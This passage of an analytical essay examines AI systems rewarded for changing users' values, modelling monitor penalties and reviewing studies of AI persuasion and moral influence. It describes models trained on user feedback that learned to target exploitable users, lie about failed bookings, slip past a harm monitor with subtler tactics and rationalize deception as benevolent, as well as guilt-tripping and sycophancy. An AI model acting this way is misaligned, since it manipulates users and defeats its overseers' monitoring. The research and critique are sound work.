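In all these examples, the person judges the system, and the system influences the person either to get better marks or as a side effect of pursuing them. When the goal is to improve someone's values, the system is marked on the values themselves. Carroll and colleagues don't analyse this case, although they remark that targeted influence is already "quite straightforward", because a developer can reward a system for the outcome. The formula below extends their model, and the conclusions from it are not theirs.

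Let g(θ) measure how kind a person in cognitive state θ is, and let θ₁, θ₂, …, θₙ be the person's cognitive states after each of n conversations. A goal of making the person kinder then tells the system to maximize the expected value of

g(θ₁) + g(θ₂) + … + g(θₙ).

A policy that doesn't influence the person leaves the probabilities of all these states unchanged, so it gets the same expected score as doing nothing. If any available policy can raise the expected score above that level, then every best policy influences the person. This result needs only one conversation in which the system can raise the expected score, whereas Theorem 1 needed a long horizon and a person who becomes easier to please.

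The formula contains θ, but not the person's opinion of the change or the action a that caused it, so, as with any outcome goal, neither consent nor method affects the score. Natural Bob's objection at least lowered the system's score by 100 points, whereas Dana's objection to becoming gentler lowers the score only if it makes Dana less kind or drives Dana away.

Honest discussion also influences people's values, so a goal that rewards influence doesn't necessarily reward manipulation. If honest discussion worked better than any other method, the best policy would be to use it. The outcome therefore depends on which methods work, and that may vary between users. Guilt might drive some people away and work very well on others. If the assistant can tell these people apart, a single policy can use guilt on those who respond to it and honest discussion with the rest.

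Some researchers think that developers should accept the influence and govern it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the dynamic-reward model but treat alignment as the task of steering how people's preferences develop, within limits that include protection against manipulation. They point out that societies already shape preferences on purpose, through moral education and anti-smoking campaigns. They also cite an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and cooperation rose overall. Many people would accept these kinds of influence, but mostly because of how they work, which a score based only on g(θ) leaves out. The limits that Kanwal and Tran want would have to come from another part of the objective.

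### Adding a penalty

An obvious way to limit manipulation is to penalize bad methods, but the penalty has to be large enough. Suppose an assistant has ten conversations with a user, and each adds 1 point to the total if the assistant discusses values honestly or 3 points if it induces guilt. Ten honest conversations earn 10 points and ten that induce guilt earn 30, so honesty scores higher only if the penalty is more than 2 points per conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which develops an interface for exposing manipulation by language models, lists guilt among the emotional tactics that AI systems can use, along with fear of missing out and appeals for sympathy.

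Now the developer adds a monitor that catches a guilt trip with probability p and subtracts c points each time it does. A guilt trip is then worth 3 − pc points on average, which is less than the 1 point for honest discussion only if pc is more than 2. If the monitor catches every guilt trip, the penalty must exceed 2 points. If it catches one in ten, the penalty must exceed 20. At that rate, a penalty of 10, more than three times the gain, would still leave each guilt trip worth an average of 3 − 1 = 2 points, twice as much as honest discussion.

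That calculation counts each gain once, but the formula for g(θ) counts a lasting change again after every later conversation. Suppose a guilt trip in the first conversation permanently raises the user's kindness by 3 points, and discussion would have permanently raised it by 1. The difference is 2 points at each of ten measurements, or 20 in all. With the same monitor, the penalty for that first guilt trip has to exceed 200.

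A very large penalty can also discourage honest discussion, because monitors sometimes flag it by mistake. Suppose this monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest discussions. In the simpler calculation, the penalty now has to exceed 40 to make guilt score worse than honest discussion. At a penalty of 41, honest discussion averages 1 − 2.05 = −1.05 points and guilt averages −1.1. The best policy is then to avoid the subject of kindness entirely, which scores 0.

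The detection rate may not stay fixed either. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) studies pairs of AI systems in which one does a task and the other audits the work. Penalties can deter bad work, but they can also weaken the auditor's incentive to check. If that lowered the detection rate in the example from 10% to 5%, the necessary penalty would double to 40, even without false alarms. Subtler guilt would also raise the necessary penalty, because the monitor would catch it less often. A penalty therefore rewards both honesty and manipulation that is harder to detect.

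### When the score rises and kindness does not

So far we have assumed that the score measures kindness correctly. In practice a company can't observe θ and would have to use a proxy, such as a questionnaire, users' donations or another model's rating of their messages. The objective then rewards the assistant for raising the proxy, which it can do without making anybody kinder. It could tell users how kind people usually answer the questionnaire, ask the questions right after a moving story, or praise high scores until users learned to report them.

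Questionnaire answers are easy to influence, even unintentionally. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people partly construct their preferences while answering. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when the description gives its survival rate than when it gives the equivalent death rate. An assistant that chose how the questions were worded or when they were asked would have a good deal of control over its own score.

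Companies have already had this problem with simpler measures. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a language model partly on a prediction of which replies would receive a "Love Reaction" from users. Messages that had received this reaction often contained phrases like "bye, sending love!", and the model began to overuse them. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly optimized version, which sometimes used the word repeatedly. Users had presumably reacted to a pleasant conversation, but the model learned to copy the goodbye at the end of it.

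*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, reports a similar experience. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, but rarely gave one to a useful clarifying question. After an experiment failed, the developers stopped training directly on predicted user reactions and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

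Measuring users' values more accurately doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate them. If making users feel guilty really does make them more generous, a model scored with a more accurate questionnaire will be rewarded more reliably for doing it. Even a perfect ban on guilt would leave the model free to coach users on their answers. A developer has to both measure values accurately and prevent manipulation, and higher scores don't show that it has done either.

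### What training experiments have found

None of this shows that a model would learn to manipulate people during training. In the best-known test, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to maximize thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other language models. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, booking a trip, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost all cases.

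Within a few rounds of training, the model behaved badly in all four settings. It encouraged simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded encouragement. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded. Conversations lasted only one or two steps, so a short horizon didn't prevent this behavior.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some of the users exploitable, describing them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and gave harmful replies only to them. This result is worrying for a kindness goal because it means training can reward a model for using guilt even if guilt doesn't work on most people.

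The safeguards gave mixed results. Safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. But in the booking setting, the model replaced lies with subtler ways of discouraging users from travelling, such as raising doubts about the weather. The monitor in the invented example would have a similar effect if it caught only crude guilt-tripping.

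Williams and colleagues also let one of their trained models reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. The model almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to users' well-being, and often treated deceiving them as acceptable for their supposed benefit, even though nobody had given it a goal of improving anyone. The researchers acknowledge that such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, but it shows that a model can produce benevolent reasons for whatever its training rewarded.

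The researchers built the exploitable users themselves, which is an obvious weakness of the experiments. Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real users give exploitable feedback. They tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase much, so the experiments don't test the long-horizon part of the theory.

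A real case followed within months, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Before release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the model's test scores looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The case shows users' approval rising along with the fault, and OpenAI relying on that approval, but it doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings because several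 things changed at once.

*Who's in Charge?* found the same pattern on a larger scale in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for example because the user left a moral judgement to Claude, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. In a separate test, a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

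One alternative to optimizing for approval is optimizing for people's well-being, which *Position* (2026) proposes for language models. The paper argues that short-term evaluations reward affirmation and so teach models to confuse emotional support with agreement. A long-term measure of well-being could correct that bias, but it would still be a measure of the user's state, so the argument about g(θ) applies to it too. An assistant could raise reported well-being by helping with a user's problems or by persuading the user to expect less from life.

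It is unclear how well simulated users stand in for real ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found that models became misaligned when trained to win over simulated audiences, but notes that real people have outside knowledge and might punish fabrications. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated and real users directly, and found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less so. This might suggest that simulations exaggerate the danger. But they could understate it in longer conversations, because models became less sycophantic after a simulated user became more so, whereas real users and models tended to become more sycophantic together.

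Researchers are extending this kind of training to whole conversations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains small assistants to maximize their average rating across all turns of a simulated conversation, which is close to real-time reward when the ratings come from the simulated user. The aim was to make the assistants more useful. The evaluation checked their answers against lists of requirements, so it doesn't show whether they also learned to manipulate.

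It also matters whether a developer trains a model on a goal or only states the goal in its instructions. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested models in six settings, each with several AI agents. In one group of tasks, incentives written into the prompt affected manipulation only when they introduced new rewards, not when they restated the existing goal in stronger words. Instructing an assistant to make users kinder may therefore encourage manipulation much less than training it on a kindness score, although the study tested games between AI agents, not conversations with people.

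All of the training experiments rewarded some form of approval, and none rewarded a measured change in users' values. Rewarding such a change could lead to less manipulation or more. Flattering someone is easier than changing their character, so a model trained to raise users' kindness scores might have much less to exploit. But a user who resents a guilt trip can give it a thumbs-down, which lowers an approval reward but doesn't affect a kindness score.

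## How persuasive AI systems are, in experiments and in ordinary use

Rewarding an AI system for changing people matters only if the system can change them. Researchers have mostly measured this ability by testing whether AI systems can shift political opinions, which are much easier to ask about than kindness. Some have also studied donations and belief in conspiracy theories.

### What makes a model persuasive

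*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what is probably the largest study of AI persuasion, with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations averaged nine minutes, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee. On average, opinions ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

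The study then compared ways of making a model more persuasive. Increasing model size had a small effect, with ten times the computing power in training predicting a gain of 1.6 points. Post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, had a larger effect and raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

One of the post-training methods is designed much like a kindness score. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will move someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the opinion change that open-source models produced. A Llama model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, which is a much larger model. A company therefore wouldn't need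 a leading model to select replies by their effect on users.

Persuasiveness also depended on the prompt. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to use moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, shifted opinions less than those given only the basic instruction.

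Personalization increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average, and never by more than 1. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about an assistant that learns each user's weaknesses, but the models had little information about participants. They had each participant's explanation of their own view and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party affiliation. An assistant that has discussed someone's marriage with them for a year has far more information about that person.

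Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Automated fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 points in open-source models, although nobody had rewarded falsehood. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

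The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. A large Llama model told to invent facts made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, an assistant scored on how much it changes its users' views could become less truthful even if false claims didn't raise its score.

### AI against expert persuaders

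Beating a control group is a low bar. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set a higher one, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. Three of the experiments concerned ten UK policy questions. Participants chatted by text with either a human or an AI persuader, without knowing which, and a control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The human persuaders had a good deal of help:

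| Human persuaders | Preparation and incentives | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £10 bonus for the top 10% | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues, about eight hours of paid research, same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
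| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week ahead, £140 an hour, same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasiveness below the AI average.

Most of the AI's lead seems to come from its ability to write long messages quickly. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters, who were among the best in the world. Saying more helped persuade people even when some of it was false. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their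 partner had made things up.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The earlier study of 19 models had found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Most of the change in opinion fades over time, but some may last.

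### Raising money for Save the Children

Changing people's survey answers is easier than changing their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), some of the same researchers found that AI conversations had sizable effects on political behaviour, but the conversations that changed attitudes most weren't reliably the ones that changed behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment therefore involved real money.

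In one experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Compared with a chat about something non-political, talking with a canvasser increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking with Claude increased it by 21 pence.

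That makes the AI more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but this ratio is much less certain than the difference of about 15 pence, which has a range of 11 to 18 pence. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio could be below two or above ten.

Of all the experiments here, this one comes closest to giving an AI the goal of making people kinder, with donations as the measure. The researchers picked the charity, the participants hadn't asked for help becoming more generous, and the AI had a target that almost nobody would object to. Unlike the instruction "make users kinder", its instructions also specified an honest method. Participants nevertheless rated it above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the study asked about, including making them anticipate regret and drawing them into larger commitments.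 Hackenburg and colleagues point out that those ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. Claude seems to have changed only the first decision, with any increase in generosity too small or too short-lived to detect.

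Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that people were giving away fractions of a pound, which may reveal little about real donations. The objection is fair, because people part more easily with an unexpected bonus than with part of their salary. But it is less reassuring about a kindness score, because a system rewarded for small gestures could score very well just by getting people to make them.

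### Advertisements, elections and conspiracy theories

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with political campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. Talking to a chatbot raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points relative to a placebo, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 points and an advertisement by 5.9. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video page blank, so Chen and colleagues adapted the advertisement's figure from an earlier study.

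The videos also lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, whereas a typical chatbot wrote over 600 words, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from the extra time people spent with them. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Instructions to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models considerably less so, which means the prompt that was useful in the 2025 study doesn't help every model.

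Chatbots can move voters even in elections, where persuasion ought to be harder because voters hear about the candidates constantly. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters in the US, Canada and Poland to talk with a chatbot that favoured one of the leading candidates. Conversations of about six minutes moved US voters by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. The technology site NoypiGeeks reports shifts of up to ten points in Canada and Poland. These effects are larger than those of typical political advertisements, but Chen and colleagues note that the advertising figures came from older experiments with different participants.

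All these experiments leave open whether an AI is more persuasive when it argues for something true than for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference in size that could be due to chance. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects, which suggests that its safeguards made little difference here.

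One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and that confidence fell to 10%. Corrections generally worked well in the study, at least when they came immediately. Without them, participants had little reason to suspect anything. On average, they rated the model that promoted a conspiracy theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked it.

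When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them stayed at about 11. In some conversations the model started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In others it still misled people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. An assistant could also palter to encourage kindness, for instance by telling a user whose brother wants a loan only about the times the brother was generous.

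The developer's choices mattered as much as the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points on average when they were allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to promote it.

Correcting false beliefs can come close to moral improvement. The ADL, a US anti-hate organisation, supported a study in which factual conversations with a chatbot lastingly reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and made people more favourable towards Jews (ADL, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*). The case against attempts to improve people would be much weaker if they all worked like this.

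### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In the experiments above, persuaders talked to people who had agreed to a conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on AI persuasion similarly ensures that participants are exposed to the messages, and does not examine whether people regard such outreach as legitimate. In ordinary life, people can ignore a message, close the window or change the subject.

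Joshua Kalla, a Yale political scientist who also worked on the comparison with advertisements, tested persuasion under more ordinary conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Kalla randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

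Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average), while the single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation.

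There are two possible explanations for the small effect. Arguments dropped into conversations about something else may not change people's minds, which would be reassuring about any covert attempt to improve people. Or economic policy may rarely have come up, so the chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. A kindness assistant would have many more, because people often talk to chatbots about partners, colleagues and relatives. Kalla's chatbot also argued only when its topic came up, whereas a system trained on a score might learn to bring the topic up itself.

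### Attention, and willingness to talk

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reaches a conclusion similar to Kalla's, that being persuasive is the easy part and getting people's attention is difficult. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI can write arguments for almost nothing, but the saving is modest because most of the cost comes from getting people's attention.

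Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its results should be visible by now, but finds no evidence of them. Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and judges current AI to be more persuasive than a typical person but less persuasive than a typical professional persuader.

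However, we can conclude little from the absence of evidence here. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, US campaigns were still experimenting with AI text messages in October 2026, mostly to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them. An effect of a point or two would also be very hard to detect in an election without a randomized experiment. Kalla's study is stronger evidence than the general impression because it had a control group.

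How far all this applies to a personal assistant depends on why people resist. A campaign has to interrupt strangers, but an assistant already has its users' attention, often daily and for their own reasons. The company has already paid to reach them, so each additional attempt to persuade them costs very little. It still lacks users who want to discuss their character, though a well-designed service could ask them whether they do.

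Once a conversation has started, people may resist an AI less than they would resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either a human or an AI. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less and spent less effort defending their own position. Tomaino proposes that people enjoy arguing with someone they might win over, and assume that an AI won't change its mind. Arguing strengthens people's existing views by making them think of supporting reasons, so people who don't argue are less protected against persuasion.

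The experiments support that explanation fairly well. When participants heard that the AI could change its mind, they argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when they received a one-way message, which they could not argue with. That fits a separate experiment with over 1,500 Americans, in which labelling written messages as AI-generated made them no less persuasive (reported in Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*).

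Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more open to the opposing side, and less hostile to it, when they believed an AI had written the message. People may reason better when they calmly consider an unfamiliar argument than when they are trying to win. But this openness helps bad arguments as much as good ones, and telling users that they are talking to an AI may do little to protect them.

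### One percentage point of 100 million users

Small effects can still add up. If an assistant has 100 million users, one percentage point is

100,000,000 × 0.01 = 1,000,000 people.

Kalla's estimate for stealth persuasion is also one point. Although that result sounds like good news, it seems to mean that a million people would give a different answer to a policy question. The arithmetic is correct, but the inference could be wrong for several reasons.

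A result can be converted into a number of people persuaded only if it measures a share of people. The 9.4 points in the study of 19 models are an average movement on a scale from 0 to 100, so they can't be converted this way. The same average could come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a lot.

The estimate is also uncertain. If Kalla's three groups were about equal, each had roughly 1,050 people. For a question that divides people evenly, chance alone can shift a simple difference between two groups that size by about 4 percentage points in either direction. Among 100 million users, the estimate of one million people moving the right way could therefore be anything from 3 million moving the wrong way to 5 million moving the right way. Adjusting for people's earlier answers can narrow that range a good deal, but when the estimated effect is one point, the true effect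 could still easily be zero.

The number of people a chatbot can convert also depends on how many disagree with it at the start. Kalla's chatbot argued against each participant's own view, so any of them could change their mind. A chatbot that pushes all users towards one position can't convert those who already hold it. If half of users already hold it, a one-point effect on the rest converts 500,000 people.

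Fading matters as well, and repetition can partly make up for it. Suppose that one month of conversations moves users by e points and that a fraction r of any shift survives to the next month. If the conversations continue, the total shift approaches

e + er + er² + … = e / (1 − r).

With e = 1 and r = 0.4, close to the one-month figure from the 2025 study, the total levels off at about 1.7 points. But the effect may not keep fading at that rate. If 60% of what was left faded every month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, whereas the AI in the study of expert persuaders kept about 14% of its effect over roughly that time. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that part of the change lasts and could accumulate. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research. Kalla's result is the best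 evidence so far that repeated conversations have little cumulative effect, at least when the topic is economic policy and the persuasion is incidental.

Finally, rival messages can cancel a persuasive effect. In an election, each side can use the same models, and in the conspiracy experiments, corrections completely undid the effect of the false claims. Kindness has no comparable opposing campaign, so if several large companies gave their assistants similar kindness goals, the assistants would all push users in the same direction. The main resistance would come from users' own views and the people around them.

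### What the experiments reveal about manipulation

Most of this evidence concerns persuasion, and a large effect is not necessarily evidence of manipulation. But these experiments don't always measure rational persuasion either. An AI that makes 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation produces one about every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to examine them. Participants were also poor at noticing the false ones.

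Results are mixed on whether lying makes AI systems more persuasive. Telling the Llama model to invent facts didn't make it any more persuasive about political issues, but telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. This may be because lies help most when there are few true arguments to use. There are plenty of true reasons to be kind, so an assistant might gain little by lying about them in general, but it could still gain by lying about a particular case, such as how badly a user's remark had hurt a friend.

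Other forms of manipulation would be hard to test on people without harming them, such as constantly making someone feel guilty, showing them warmth only when they behave well, or building up pressure over months. Linch thinks such ethical limits, along with practical ones, make laboratory experiments understate what models could do.

Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch reports that they appear to have changed minds more successfully than 98% of the forum's users. The researchers dropped the study after a public outcry, and Reddit later let the forum's moderators release the AI-written comments. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses those comments for tactics such as adopting an identity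 and claiming authority. Because the accounts combined invented lives with ordinary arguments, their success doesn't show how much the lies contributed.

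## What conversations with AI do to people's moral values

Someone can change their mind about the minimum wage and still care about the same things. An assistant that made people kinder would have to change what they care about, and a person's overall ranking of values normally takes years to shift. Few experiments have tested whether talking to an AI can speed this up, and most of them measured something close to values rather than values themselves, such as how wrong people consider a particular act or whether they intend to apologise after a quarrel.

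### A chatbot that argued about right and wrong

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does poor work. In another, a man loudly tells his wife that the dinner she cooked tastes awful. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the same act again. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts once more.

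For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act with the participant and secretly tried to change their rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. For the other four acts, a second chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

The persuading chatbot worked mostly by asking questions. Its instructions described it as a neutral coach and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. To make people stricter, it brought up points such as foreseeable harm and better alternatives. To make them more lenient, it brought up the pressure the wrongdoer was under, or the chance that the harm could be undone. A good teacher might bring up the same points, and participants would have found it hard to tell this chatbot from a neutral questioner such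 as Lara's SocrAI.

These are the average ratings of the 26 people who heard arguments in both directions and came back after two weeks:

| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgement | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgement | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The immediate rise of 1.25 points is about 16% of the scale's range, and the fall of 0.39 points is about 5%. In the study of 19 models, political conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points out of 100, so moral judgements of this kind don't seem much harder to move than political opinions. The sample is small, though, and the figures for strictness come from only those 26 people.

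### The pull of the midpoint

A more serious problem is that the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose someone who would usually give the manager a 6 gives an 8 after an argument with their own boss. Because 8 is above the midpoint, the chatbot argues for leniency. Two weeks later the person will probably give something closer to 6 again, and the chatbot will seem to have caused the fall.

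Teng and colleagues checked for drift by splitting the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group changed noticeably during the session, whereas the ratings the chatbot argued about moved in both directions. Drift therefore doesn't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high control ratings fell without any persuasion.

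This undermines the paper's claim that the effect grew stronger with time. All 47 returning participants had heard arguments for leniency, and their average rating of those acts fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight away and to 6.81 after two weeks. The later fall is 0.17 points, and the average control rating also fell by 0.17 points over those two weeks. Measured from the start, the fall was 0.67 points after a persuasive conversation and 0.20 after an unrelated one, which leaves

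0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47 points

for the chatbot. Even that is probably too high, because the control average mixes high ratings, which drifted down, with low ones, which if anything drifted up. The chatbot's effect probably lasted for two weeks, but there is no good evidence that it grew.

Talking about cats is also a weak comparison. Participants who discussed the manager spent five minutes thinking about what the manager did, and some might have moderated their view without hearing any argument. A neutral conversation about the same act would have separated the effect of thinking from the effect of persuasion.

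It is also doubtful that the study measured values. People rated the same acts each time, so someone might have become more forgiving of this particular manager without caring less about fairness. Arguments for leniency had no clear effect on how much punishment people wanted, and arguments for strictness increased it only at the two-week follow-up. Teng and colleagues reply that the chatbot's instructions targeted only the immorality ratings, and that punishment is a separate kind of judgement.

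The chatbot never tried to make strict people stricter or lenient people more lenient. This is the most important gap in the evidence for a kindness goal, because a company that wanted kinder users would push all of them in one direction, including many who were already on that side of the midpoint.

### An assistant with no goal of changing anyone

Conversations can also affect how people rank their values even when nobody intends it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* studied 200 US adults. In each of three rounds, they read a real dilemma, wrote advice for the person facing it, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, a 23-year-old provides most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability but has signed a lease on a home two hours away.

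In the second round, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations. Each model was instructed to act as a "thinking partner" and help people reason without advocating any values or recommending anything.

The main score was

average importance of personal values − average importance of social values.

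The personal values were achievement, power and values connected with independence and novelty. The social values included benevolence and universalism, the two closest to kindness, along with tradition, conformity and security. Participants rated how well each value described them on a scale from 1 to 6. Compared with people who only read the text, participants' scores moved toward the personal values by 0.43 points after a conversation with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. All three groups were slightly on the social side before the conversation and slightly on the personal side after it. By the third round, which involved no AI, the difference had disappeared.

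An assistant may therefore change people's values even if its developer never gave it the goal of improving them, and the change may be unwelcome. Almost all of the shift came from higher ratings for achievement and power. Participants' raw ratings of concern for others changed little, but that concern became less important relative to other values, which is the opposite of what a company hoping for kinder users would want.

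It is unclear why all three models moved people the same way. The paper suggests that the models share a bias towards the individualistic values common in Western countries. But people who talked to a model spent about four minutes longer on the task than people who read the text, and some of the shift could come from that extra time.

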